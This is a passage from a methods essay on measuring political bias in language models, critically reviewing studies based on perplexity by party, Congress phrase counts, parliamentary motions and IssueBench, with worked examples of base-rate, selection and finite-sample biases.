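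The original language of a speech raises a similar issue, because the groups draw their members from different countries. When Lerner and Yvon controlled for original language, party still had a separate effect on COMET scores in nearly all language pairs. For BLEU scores, the effect remained in 179 to 287 pairs, depending on the model, and for one model this was fewer than half of the pairs. They ran these checks only on translation quality, and not on the perplexity of programmes and national speeches, where the evidence of bias against the far right is clearest.

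Register, the level and style of language, also affects perplexity. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a small model scored sentences that mention social groups. Sentences with the word "black" had about ten times the average perplexity of sentences with an archaic slur for the same people. The survey attributes such gaps to how common a word is and to the register around it, so this result is not evidence that the model favoured the slur. In parliaments, ministers often read prepared statements, while opposition members improvise and interrupt. The Socialists governed Portugal from 2015 to 2024, so their speeches in the sample include a good deal of ministerial prose, while Chega spoke only from the opposition. Government office cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Communists also spoke only from the opposition and the models predicted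 their speeches about as well as the Socialists'.

Leakage could lower the perplexity of a party's texts if they appear in the training data. It would widen the party gap only if it were uneven, for instance because newspapers quote large parties more. For the translation study, Lerner and Yvon avoided two models trained on European Parliament debates. They also report that only 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's translations matched the human version word for word. This rules out wholesale copying of translations, but the model may still have seen many of the speeches in a single language, which would be enough to lower their perplexity.

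Party size is a different kind of factor from topic or register. If a model predicts a small party's writing badly because it has seen little of it, that is a flaw in the model, and a user who belongs to the party has reason to complain. Controlling for party size would hide the effect that Lerner and Yvon wanted to find.

There is strong evidence for a party gap in these texts, at least for nationalist and social democratic parties, but weak evidence that the models cause most of it.

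### Left and right in the training data

Lerner and Yvon suspect that the gaps arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Across the European groups, the perplexity of base models and of their instruction-tuned versions had a correlation of 0.97 or higher, so later training barely changed how the groups ranked. This fits their explanation, but the correlation would also be high if some groups' texts were harder to predict, because they would be harder for both versions.

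The makers of their models do not publish the training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three other model families with open data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They randomly sampled 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets and had two language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the datasets for the first stage of training, about 5.4% of documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the two datasets for later training, only about 2.5% leaned either way, but left-leaning documents were 4.5 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones.

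Ceron and colleagues also measured the balance of support and opposition on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, in the documents and in the models' answers to questions from European voting guides. The average correlation between the two was 0.88. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the one for Pythia was not significant. Ceron and colleagues stress that the result does not establish causation.

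The labels also need some caution. In a test on news articles, the labelling models correctly identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, which suggests that the true imbalance may be larger. In a separate check of documents from news outlets of known leaning, 80 to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets included in the check (79%) were classed as left-leaning.

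An excess of left-leaning text would explain only part of the party gap. It would help explain why nationalist parties come last, but on its own it predicts that the radical left should do at least as well as the social democrats, and the radical left does worse. Conservatives also outrank the left in all ten models in the ten-language comparison. A better candidate is that the training data contain a lot of mainstream political prose and little from the margins. Testing this would take a similar study with finer labels than left and right, in more languages, of data that the tested models actually learned from.

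### When groups break the rules at different rates

Perplexity has no correct answers. Other tests do, such as whether a post contains abuse or a false claim, and there a party gap can arise because the groups really behave differently. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of posts that break a rule and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. In one group 10% of posts break the rule, and in another 20%. The shares of posts it flags are

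- first group: 0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 5 = 12.5%
- second group: 0.20 × 80 + 0.80 × 5 = 20%

The classifier has the same error rates in both groups, so the 7.5-point gap comes entirely from the base rates, the shares of posts that break the rule. Flagging 12.5% of each group would require error rates that differ between the groups. If the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, the classifier could detect only 42.5% of violations in the second group.

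Equal error rates do not satisfy every idea of fairness. In the first group, 64% of flagged posts break the rule, compared with 80% in the second. A flag in the first group is therefore more likely to be wrong, and flagged members of that group could reasonably object.

Flagging rates alone don't show what causes the gap. A group would also have 20% of its posts flagged if only 10% broke the rule and the classifier wrongly flagged 13.3% of the others. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know which posts actually break the rule, from a source that doesn't share any bias the classifier may have. If the test dataset includes the same number of violations from each group, the flagging rates will match in the test, and the 7.5-point gap will appear only when the classifier is in use.

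Mohsen Mosleh, Qi Yang and colleagues studied Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 US election in a *Nature* paper, which Mosleh (2024) summarised in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. They drew a random sample of 9,000 from 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag for Donald Trump and half one for Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

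To find out whether the groups had behaved differently beforehand, the researchers looked at the news links each user had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites (20 mainstream, 20 highly partisan and 20 fake). Critics of earlier studies had argued that fact-checkers lean left, which would make conservatives' sources look worse than they are, so the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to MIT Sloan, co-author David Rand's business school, the difference remained even when only Republicans did the rating.

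Mosleh and colleagues conclude that unequal suspension is not evidence of bias, since a neutral rule against misinformation would also have produced it. They do not claim to have shown that Twitter was neutral. The study links suspensions to the sharing of poor sources, but Twitter also suspended accounts for spam and abuse, and a site's overall rating is a crude measure of whether a particular link is true. The sample consists of people who campaigned online for a candidate, so it is weak evidence about other voters, but the researchers found similar differences in seven further datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

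In a follow-up, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) replaced ratings of sites with judgements of individual posts. They used Community Notes, a system on X in which users propose corrections to posts and other users vote on them. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree approve it. Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed about 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats'. Of the notes on Republicans' posts, 10.4% were approved, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. As a result, Republicans received 2.3 times as many helpful notes.

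The requirement for agreement deals fairly well with biased raters. The party difference grew once a note needed support from both sides, whereas it should have shrunk if Democrats had simply been eager to flag their opponents. Whether the ratio of 2.3 reflects behaviour also depends on how much each side posts. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts on all subjects, Renault and colleagues found more by Democrats than by Republicans. But Törnberg found that by 2024 Republicans wrote somewhat more of the political posts on X. The fairest denominator would be posts that make a checkable claim, which nobody has counted by party. A modest Republican lead in political posting would still explain only a small part of the ratio.

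### Whether to hold topic constant

When Renault and colleagues controlled for the post's topic and the poster's audience, the odds that a proposed note won approval were still 63% higher for notes on Republicans' posts. Republicans' share of approved notes was 64% on the economy and 82% on health. They received the majority of corrections in every subject area, so the mix of topics cannot have created the difference. The mix does affect the overall Republican share, which would be larger in a year dominated by a pandemic.

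Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should remove the influence of topic. Suppose a model correctly translates 90% of sentences about the economy and 80% of sentences about immigration, whichever party they come from. A nationalist party devotes 60% of its sentences to immigration and a social democratic party 10%, and the rest of each party's sentences are about the economy. The model then gets 84% of the nationalists' sentences right and 89% of the social democrats'. This gap is a composition effect, because it comes entirely from the parties' different mixes of topics.

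Topic should be held constant because the five-point gap comes from what the party's speakers talk about, not from their opinions. The model would do just as badly on a social democrat's speech about immigration. A developer who tried to close the gap by making the model friendlier to nationalist views would not fix its weakness on immigration speeches.

But choosing what to talk about is a large part of politics. A party that campaigns on immigration is telling voters that immigration matters more than other things. Its members get worse translations of the speeches they actually give, whereas a comparison that adjusts for topic estimates how well the model would translate a hypothetical party that talks about the economy as much as everyone else. The model's weakness on immigration may also have a political cause, for example if the people who built the training data filtered out many angry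 texts on the subject.

When a comparison holds topic constant, the size of the party gap depends heavily on how narrowly the researcher defines topics. "Immigration" is broad enough for both sides to discuss, while "border security" and "refugee rights" each already suggest a position. Narrower categories remove more of what distinguishes the parties, until the comparison is between nearly identical texts and finds hardly any gap. Ceron and colleagues found that left- and right-leaning documents shared many subjects, including climate protection and relations with China. But affordable housing and minority rights were typical of the left, and taxation, gun laws and Christianity of the right. The annotators who labelled the news articles in their validation data were instructed to consider which issues an article covered when judging its slant. With labels like these, holding topic constant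 would remove part of what "left" and "right" mean in the dataset.

Length is an easier case, at least for bits per character. Longer texts get lower scores on that measure largely because of how the average works, so correcting for length removes an artifact. Long sentences may, however, be harder to translate. If so, a party whose members speak in long sentences gets worse translations, and correcting for length would remove a difference that users experience.

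The overall gap between parties shows which party's texts get worse results, provided the sample matches the mix of texts the parties actually produce or the researcher reweights it to match. The gap between parties within a topic is better evidence about whether the model reacts to the party or its views.

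## Comparing a model's wording with speeches in Congress

Most of the tests so far score a model on texts that it reads. Researchers can also have the model write, then measure which party's language its text resembles. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) did this with speeches from the US Congress. The comparison needs no questionnaire or human labels. The scores show whether one text is closer to Democratic speech than another, but a score of zero does not necessarily mean that the wording is neutral.

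The idea comes from *What Drives Media Slant?*, in which Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) looked for phrases that one party used far more than the other in the 2005 Congressional Record, then counted those phrases in 433 American newspapers. For the tax on the property of people who have died, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

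### From phrase counts to a score

Rozado adapted the method to language models in six steps:

1. Collect remarks from the Congressional Record for 2010 to 2022 and remove very common words, including congressional ones such as "chairman".
2. Count every two-word phrase for each party and compute a chi-square score, which measures how unevenly the parties use it.
3. Sample 5,000 *New York Times* articles from each of the same years. Drop any phrase that is not among the 200,000 most frequent in those articles, and also drop the 100 most frequent, which include names such as New York.
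4. Keep the 1,000 highest-scoring phrases for each party.
5. Have each model write 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures.
6. Count the 2,000 phrases in the model's text and compare their frequencies with those in each party's speech.

For the chi-square score, write a and b for the number of times Republicans and Democrats use a phrase, and A and B for their uses of all other phrases:

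score = (a × B − b × A)² / ((a + b) × (a + A) × (b + B) × (A + B))

The score is zero if the phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech. It also rises with how often the phrase is used. If both parties speak the same amount, a phrase with 1,000 Republican and 500 Democratic uses scores about eight times as high as one with 20 Republican uses and no Democratic ones. The lists can therefore include common phrases that one party uses somewhat more, as well as slogans. The Republican phrases Rozado mentions include "fiscal year" and "marine corps".

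For the last step, Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of frequencies p and q:

JSD = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

Here H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and (p + q) / 2 describes an imaginary text that mixes the two texts equally. The divergence is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no words in common (*Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, 2020). In *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) interpret it as the average information a word gives about which of the two texts it came from.

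Rozado measured how far a model's wording diverges from the Democrats' and from the Republicans', then subtracted the Republican figure from the Democratic one. A negative result means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'.

Suppose a model writes "estate tax" nine times out of ten and "death tax" once. With the 2005 counts, its divergence is 0.51 from the Republicans and less than 0.01 from the Democrats, so its score is −0.51. But "estate tax" is also the tax's name in federal law, so a guide for accountants would get a similar score.

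### What the models wrote

Rozado tested 20 conversational models, six base models and two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, with extra training on politically slanted text. The wording of all 20 conversational models was closer to that of the Democrats. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current chatbots.

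The phrase comparison was one of four methods in the report, which Rozado published with the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. For two of the others, Rozado used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify whether the models' policy recommendations leaned left or right and whether their comments on public figures were positive or negative. For the fourth, Rozado gave the models three political orientation tests, ten times each. The conversational models leaned left on average by all four methods. The base models scored near the centre on the orientation tests but leaned slightly left by the other methods.

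This agreement supports the direction of the result, but less strongly than four independent measurements would, because three of the methods used the same collection of model-written texts. An unbalanced choice of topics or people could affect all three. Rozado also combined the four results into a ranking of conversational models, from Google's Gemma 1.1 2B as the least biased to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most. To put the methods on a common scale, Rozado subtracted the average across models from each result, so zero on the combined scale represents the average model, which is not necessarily politically neutral.

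### Where artifacts can enter

The phrase lists come from floor speeches, but the models wrote advice and short profiles, so a difference between kinds of text can look like a difference in politics. By Rozado's numbers, each model produced 810 policy recommendations and 4,350 comments on public figures (84% of its texts). A legislator who defends a budget has to mention the "fiscal year". A chatbot that suggests improvements to health policy seldom needs that phrase but will probably mention "health insurance", which Rozado lists as a Democratic phrase.

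In an extreme case of this problem, Gentzkow and Shapiro left one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, out of their analysis because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of the score came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts liberal views in Congress. The *Defender* is a Black newspaper and needed the phrase to describe its own community. The same phrase is on Rozado's Democratic list, so a model that describes a Black politician's career may score closer to the Democrats without expressing an opinion.

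The party that uses a phrase more can also change over time. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) lists the most partisan phrases in selected sessions of Congress. "Minimum wage" is one of the ten most Republican phrases of 1987–88, whereas Rozado found it on the Democratic list. "American people" was among the most Democratic phrases in 2007–08 and the most Republican in 2015–16. Rozado's lists pool speeches from three presidencies, so they may partly reflect which party was in opposition when a subject came up.

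Rozado used the newspaper filter to remove phrases that are rare outside Congress, but this makes one newspaper the standard for ordinary usage. If the *Times* avoids a Republican slogan, that slogan drops off the list and a less distinctive phrase takes its place. Each party still has 1,000 phrases, but the Republican ones become a weaker sign of conservative writing. A researcher could check for this by counting how many phrases each party lost and repeating the filter with a politically balanced group of newspapers.

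The prompts themselves can raise the count of partisan phrases. Rozado lists "voting rights" both as a topic the models had to write about and as a typical Democratic phrase. An answer on that topic almost has to use the phrase, whatever position it takes. Other topics, such as states' rights and the Second Amendment, probably favour Republican phrases, so the net effect could go either way. The choice of public figures also affects the count, because a profile of a senator usually mentions the senator's causes. If the list contained more Democrats than Republicans, even a neutral model would use more Democratic phrases. Rozado published the prompts and the models' answers, so other researchers can repeat the count without the phrases that appear in the prompts. They can also compare the parties' phrases separately for each topic and each group of figures.

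RightwingGPT may have leaned only slightly towards the Republicans because it is less slanted than LeftwingGPT. Rozado suggests another possible reason, which is that Republican legislators may use phrases that are less common in everyday English than Democrats do. For example, "domestic violence" and "unemployment benefits" may appear in ordinary writing more often than "balanced budget" and "southern border". Rozado calls this speculative because there is no agreed record of everyday language.

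As a simplified example, suppose that 70% of the listed phrases Democrats use are from the Democratic list, 70% of those Republicans use are from the Republican list, and 60% of those in everyday English are from the Democratic list. If we compare only these shares, an apolitical writer who uses everyday English has a divergence of 0.01 from the Democrats and 0.07 from the Republicans, which gives a score of about −0.06. A model that wrote exactly like this person would appear to lean left.

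### What the news outlets confirm

To validate the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. Rozado gave each outlet one score for each year and compared it with the outlet's AllSides rating on a five-step scale from left to right. The correlation was 0.80, so outlets that AllSides places further right tended to use more of the phrases that Republicans favour in Congress.

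This is good evidence that the phrases have political content outside Congress and that the method can put outlets in roughly the right order. The evidence is less precise than one would expect from a sample of a million articles, because the ratings cover only 48 outlets and observations of the same outlet in different years are not independent.

The correlation does not depend on where zero falls on the scale. If every outlet's score moved 0.1 towards the Democrats, the correlation would still be 0.80, although some outlets might cross from the Republican side to the Democratic one. Gentzkow and Shapiro state explicitly that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a standard of unbiased reporting. Rozado's claim that all conversational models are closer to the Democrats is correct about the sign of the difference, but that sign indicates a left-leaning bias only if a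 neutral text would score zero.

If the sample of outlets were politically balanced, their average score could serve as a provisional zero point for news articles. It might not suit policy advice or profiles of politicians, because phrase lists can perform very differently on another kind of text. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict legislators' ideology from 1,000 partisan phrases in congressional speeches. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the vote-based ideology scores of legislators outside its training data, but at only 0.23 with human ratings of 250 television news segments.

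The drop is probably partly because a segment has only about 800 words and may contain few of the 1,000 phrases, while Rozado's scores for outlets used far more text. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dutta and colleagues also measured how the wording of each cable news segment differs from that of broadcast news. On the 224 segments this method could score, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.82. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the phrases' source, but it suggests that phrase counts work better when the reference texts come from the same medium.

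### Why small samples exaggerate party differences

Comparisons of phrase counts are also subject to finite-sample bias, even when all the texts are of the same kind. This is a systematic error that arises when the sample is small relative to the number of possible words or phrases. Most phrases then appear only a few times, and chance alone makes many of them look typical of one party.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy studied it in congressional speeches from 1873 to 2016. They defined partisanship by imagining an observer who knows how often each party uses each phrase, but starts with no idea of a speaker's party. The observer hears one phrase and updates. Write rⱼ and dⱼ for the shares of Republicans' and Democrats' speech that consist of phrase j. The probability that the observer then assigns to the speaker being a Republican is

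ρⱼ = rⱼ / (rⱼ + dⱼ)

Partisanship is the probability that the observer assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σⱼ rⱼ × ρⱼ + ½ Σⱼ dⱼ × (1 − ρⱼ)

If the parties speak identically, every ρⱼ is 0.5 and so is π. If they have no phrases in common, π is 1. For the two tax phrases in 2005, π is 0.77.

Nobody knows the true shares, so the obvious approach is to put the observed shares into the formula. This is the plug-in estimate, and it is too high. Suppose that each party draws 100 phrases at random from the same 1,000 equally likely phrases. The parties do not differ at all, so the true value is 0.5. But take any phrase in the Republican sample. The chance that none of the 100 Democratic draws produced it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For these phrases, the observed ρ is 1, as if only Republicans ever used them. For most of the other 10%, each party used the phrase once, and ρ is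 0.5. The average for the Republican sample is therefore about

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95

The same reasoning applies to the Democratic sample, so the plug-in estimate of π is about 0.95. This implies that an observer could identify a speaker's party almost perfectly from a single phrase, when in fact the observer would do no better than chance.

The error arises because each phrase enters the formula twice. When Republicans happen to use a phrase an extra time, this raises both rⱼ, the weight on that phrase, and ρⱼ, the estimate of how Republican the phrase is, so the two errors reinforce each other. Unlike the sampling bias in Meng's formula, this bias shrinks as the amount of text grows. In the example, the plug-in estimate falls to about 0.72 with 1,000 draws per party and to about 0.525 with 10,000.

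Even the complete congressional record is too small to make the bias negligible. After cleaning, Gentzkow and colleagues had 287 million uses of 508,352 different phrases over 72 sessions of Congress. That is about four million uses per session, or about eight per phrase, and a few common phrases account for many of the uses. Removing rare phrases helps little, since a significant bias remained even when the researchers excluded 99% of phrases.

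### Leaving out the speaker and shuffling the parties

The first remedy that Gentzkow and colleagues propose is a leave-out estimator, which keeps the two errors apart:

1. Set one speaker aside.
2. Estimate every ρⱼ from the speech of all the others.
3. Use these values to compute the average probability that the observer assigns to the speaker's true party.
4. Repeat for every speaker, average within each party, and then average the two parties.

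In the example with 1,000 phrases, the estimator drops any phrase that only the absent Republican used, because nobody else's speech provides a value for ρ. The phrase therefore no longer counts as evidence that Republicans favour it. If someone else did use the phrase, that person is about as likely to be a Democrat as a Republican, so the estimate is close to 0.5. A small bias remains because ρ is a ratio of uncertain quantities.

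Gentzkow and colleagues instead prefer an estimator that shrinks estimated party differences towards zero unless the data support them. It also adjusts for speakers' region, state, chamber and other characteristics. Without this adjustment, a regional expression could count as partisan merely because one party holds more seats in the region. Even with it, some place names rank as partisan. For example, "Calumet region", an industrial area near Chicago, is among the most Democratic phrases of 1947–48.

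Gentzkow and colleagues checked the estimators with a shuffled-label test, in which they randomly reassigned party labels to the speakers and recalculated partisanship. Shuffling removes any true relation between party and wording but leaves the number of phrases and the amount of speech unchanged. The correct value is therefore 0.5 in every session, and any systematic difference from 0.5 is bias.

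The plug-in estimate failed the shuffled-label test badly. It was far above 0.5, and it rose and fell over the years much as it did with the real labels. Most of the changes in partisanship it appeared to show came from changes in its bias, which depends on how much members spoke. The leave-out and preferred estimators stayed close to 0.5 in the same test.

The correction changes the historical conclusion. The plug-in estimate implies that congressional language was much more partisan in the past. An earlier index by Jensen and colleagues (2012) also implied that polarisation had once been as high as in recent years or higher, but in the shuffled-label test, that index showed a similar decline over the early decades. The corrected figures show a late rise instead:

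| Session of Congress | Probability of guessing the party from one minute of speech |
|---|---|
| 1873–75 | 54% |
| 1989–90 | 57% |
| 2007–09 | 73% |

A minute of speech contains about 33 phrases after cleaning. The percentages are the average probability that the observer assigns to the true party, not the share of correct guesses. *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Hofmarcher, Vávra and colleagues, 2022) found the same recent pattern in Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017 using a different kind of model, so the rise does not depend on one estimator.

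Gentzkow and colleagues also separated the choice of topic from the choice of words within a topic, and found that most of the increase came from the parties using different words for the same topic. This supports the basic idea behind Rozado's comparison, since wording can reveal a speaker's party even when the topic is fixed. It also means that comparing answers one topic at a time would not remove all the political content.

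### Finding a zero point for models

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has its own finite-sample bias. Gerlach and colleagues show that two samples from the same source have a divergence above zero on average. If each sample contains N phrases and the source has V different ones, the estimated entropy of each sample is too low by about V / (2N) nats (units based on natural logarithms). The estimated entropy of the mixture, which has twice as many observations, is too low by only about V / (4N), so the divergence is too high by about V / (4N). With 2,000 possible phrases and 10,000 observed in each sample, this bias is about 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits.

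Unequal sample sizes change the bias, but *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) found in tests on books that the divergence was fairly robust to differences in length. Rozado's method subtracts one divergence from another, and both use the same model text, so part of the error cancels. The remaining error is probably small for a model with thousands of answers, but it could matter for a model that seldom uses the listed phrases, or for a single topic with 30 answers.

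A shuffled-label test would measure this remaining error. A researcher would shuffle the party labels among members of Congress, draw up new phrase lists, and score the same model texts again. Over many shuffles, the spread of the scores would show how large a difference chance alone can produce. An average other than zero would show a bias that arises because one party spoke more than the other. However, the test cannot detect that Republican phrases are rarer in everyday English, because shuffling breaks the link between Republicans and their phrases.

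Apolitical human text can help with that problem. Repair manuals, hospital leaflets and local sports reports should score about zero if the measure is neutral. If their scores lean towards the Democrats, the phrase lists favour Democrats even in text without political content. A researcher would need a lot of such text, because most of it contains few of the 2,000 phrases. The topics should also vary widely, because hospital leaflets alone would contain "health insurance" far more often than "southern border".

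Advice written by people is the closest match to what the models produced. Reports by the Congressional Research Service, whose staff advise members of both parties, could serve as one reference. Better still, researchers could ask equal numbers of conservative and progressive policy experts to answer the same prompts at similar length. Suppose the progressives average −0.14, the conservatives −0.02 and a model −0.10. Both groups are on the Democratic side of zero, so a reader judging by the sign alone would label even the conservatives left-leaning. The midpoint between the two groups is −0.08, and the model is only 0.02 to the left of it.

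Comparisons between models depend less on the zero point. If two models answer the same prompts and the phrase lists shift both scores equally far towards the Democrats, the difference between the scores is still correct. The shift may not be equal if one model writes longer answers or repeats the prompt's wording more often, so answer length and repetition of the prompt need checking too.

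## How the choice of issues moves the result

Another list of topics and public figures could have given Rozado's models different scores. Suppose that a model sides with the left on 60% of economic questions and 40% of cultural ones. A test with three economic questions for every cultural one gives

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55%

and a test with the reverse mix gives

0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 45%

The model seems to lean left in the first test and right in the second, although it has not changed. Adding questions in the same proportions would make each score more precise without making it less misleading. No mix is obviously correct. Equal numbers of economic and cultural questions would give 50%, but that assumes the two matter equally. Reporting the 60% and the 40% separately avoids that assumption, though each figure is still an average over narrower subjects, such as taxes and pensions.

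### Motions from three parliaments

Researchers can keep their own preferences out of the choice of issues by using parliamentary motions, in which members ask the government to act or express a view. Chen and colleagues build their benchmarks this way in their study of parliamentary votes. They point out that the usual questionnaires contain only 20 to 65 statements, all picked by experts.

| Parliament | Period | Motions | Parties |
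|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

Chen and colleagues tested eight general models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama3-8B, and two models specialised in Norwegian or Spanish. All are small or old by current standards. The researchers gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because preambles often contain persuasive language. The models had to answer "for" or "against", with "abstain" also allowed for Spain.

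The simpler of the two measures used to compare the models' answers with party votes is agreement, the share of motions on which a model's answer matched a party's vote. In all three countries, agreement was higher with left-wing, green and social-democratic parties than with conservative and far-right ones. In the Netherlands, it was high for the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour and DENK, and lowest for two far-right parties, the PVV and Forum for Democracy.

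The other method places models and parties on a map. One axis runs from the economic left to the right, and the other from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist values. Political scientists have already scored most of the parties on both axes in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a party's scores from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In tests that left out one party at a time, votes accounted for 81 to 97% of the variation in the scores. These tests show that the regression works for parties, but a model may vote unlike any party.

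In the Dutch results, the models were near the centre-left on the economic axis, as the agreement figures would suggest. On the cultural axis they scored around 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats, while GreenLeft–Labour and the Party for the Animals scored around 1 to 2. The same votes therefore make the models look culturally progressive by the agreement figures and moderate by the axis scores.

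Chen and colleagues also repeated each motion with a party's name attached. Most models became less supportive when the motion supposedly came from a right-wing or far-right party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. Some others, such as Llama2-7B, often became more supportive whichever party was named. Because the text of the motion stays the same, this experiment is better evidence of a reaction to parties than the agreement figures are. The choice of motions can still affect the size of the reaction, because a model that supports 30% of unattributed motions can lose at most 30 points, compared with 90 points for a model that supports 90%.

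### Who decides what parliament votes on

Chen and colleagues included all motions voted on in each period, which they regard as a protection against selection bias. This removes the researchers' own choices but leaves the selection to members of parliament, who have political reasons for what they choose.

Governing parties can pursue their aims through ministers and bills, so opposition parties have more reason to submit motions. They may also submit motions to force opponents into an awkward vote. A subject on which the parties agree will produce few motions, however much it matters to voters. Some motions never reach a vote, for example because a minister promises what the sponsor wants. Since each motion counts once, a party that submits 400 has four times as much influence on the benchmark as one that submits 100.

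A coalition agreement can also make a governing party reject a motion it would have supported in opposition.

The four Dutch parties with high agreement were all in opposition throughout 2022–2024, and the Norwegian parties that models agreed with most (Red, the Socialist Left and the Greens) were never in government between 2018 and 2024. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect how opposition parties vote rather than left-wing views. This cannot explain all of it, because Forum for Democracy was also in opposition throughout but did not have high agreement, and in Spain the models agreed most with the left even though the Socialists have governed since 2018.

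Researchers could measure the effect in Norway, where a Labour-led government replaced a Conservative-led one in October 2021. If the parties' roles in government and opposition matter, a model's agreement with Labour should fall after that date and its agreement with the Conservatives should rise. The Norwegian dataset includes each motion's date and sponsors, so researchers could make this comparison and also report agreement separately for motions from each party.

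### A program that votes for everything

Who tables the motions matters especially if a model tends to say yes. Imagine a program that votes for every motion without reading it. Its agreement with a party equals the share of motions that the party supported. Suppose that a left-wing and a right-wing party each support 90% of motions from their own side and 30% from the other, and that 70% of motions come from the left. The program's agreement is then

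- with the left-wing party: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72%
- with the right-wing party: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48%

The program looks left-wing without having any political content, and if 70% of motions came from the right, the two figures would swap. A weaker habit has a smaller effect. If a model votes for a share q of motions regardless of their content, and a party supports a share s, their expected agreement is

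q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s)

With q = 0.8, the model would agree with the left-wing party on 63% of motions and with the right-wing party on 49%. Only agreement above these figures would be evidence of a political view.

Chen and colleagues report no such baseline, although they recognised that models can favour one answer. When they tested whether rewording the prompt changed a model's votes, they adjusted for how often the model had voted each way, and found that models with a strong tendency towards one answer changed that answer less often. They made no similar adjustment to the agreement figures. Those figures are therefore weak evidence that the models hold left-wing views, because it is unclear how much of the difference comes from a tendency to vote yes.

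Researchers could also mark the program's position on the map for comparison. Because the regression is linear, models that differed only in how often they voted "for" would lie roughly along a straight line. The models in the Spanish map do form a nearly straight diagonal, but this is only a hint, since they would also do so if Spanish parties' economic and cultural positions were closely related. The two GPT models usually gave their chosen answer a probability close to 1. Chen and colleagues interpret this as strong ideological commitment, but a fixed habit of saying yes would produce equally high probabilities.

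Anyone can calculate this baseline from the published party votes without running a model. A more demanding check is to rewrite each motion to propose the opposite. A model with a position on nuclear power should support one version and reject the other, while a model biased toward agreement will often support both.

### Issues from users' own prompts

The subjects that parliaments vote on may differ from those that people raise with a chatbot. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, therefore took their issues from real conversations:

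1. They collected the opening prompts of 1.77 million conversations from five sources, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.
2. They kept English prompts and removed those on clearly unrelated subjects such as programming, which left 408,000.
3. GPT-4 identified 32,000 of these as related to political issues.
4. A clustering program sorted about 20,000 of them into 396 groups of at least 15 similar prompts.
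5. The researchers removed groups that consisted of spam, very toxic prompts, general writing formats or requests for predictions. They named one issue for each of the remaining 212 groups.
6. Four graduate students took the 8,700 political prompts that asked for help with writing and replaced the issue with a placeholder. This produced 3,916 different templates, with the users' spelling mistakes intact.

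Röttger and colleagues wrote a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each issue, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version with every template gave 2.49 million prompts. They used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models from 2024, and had Llama-3.1-70B rate the stance of each answer on a five-point scale.

With neutral wording, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of these, that stance was favourable or critical rather than neutral. The other models behaved similarly. The models differed most on two issues about Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was less critical than the others. Leaving these two issues off the list would have hidden the clearest difference between the models.

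Taking issues from users is better than having researchers think up a list, but it introduces its own selection bias. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied 81% of the political prompts, so the issues reflect the unusual users of those two sites. About 39% of political prompts did not fit into any group, and a question about a clinic closing in one Ohio town would probably be one of them. The benchmark gives each issue equal weight, even though the groups ranged from 15 to 540 prompts.

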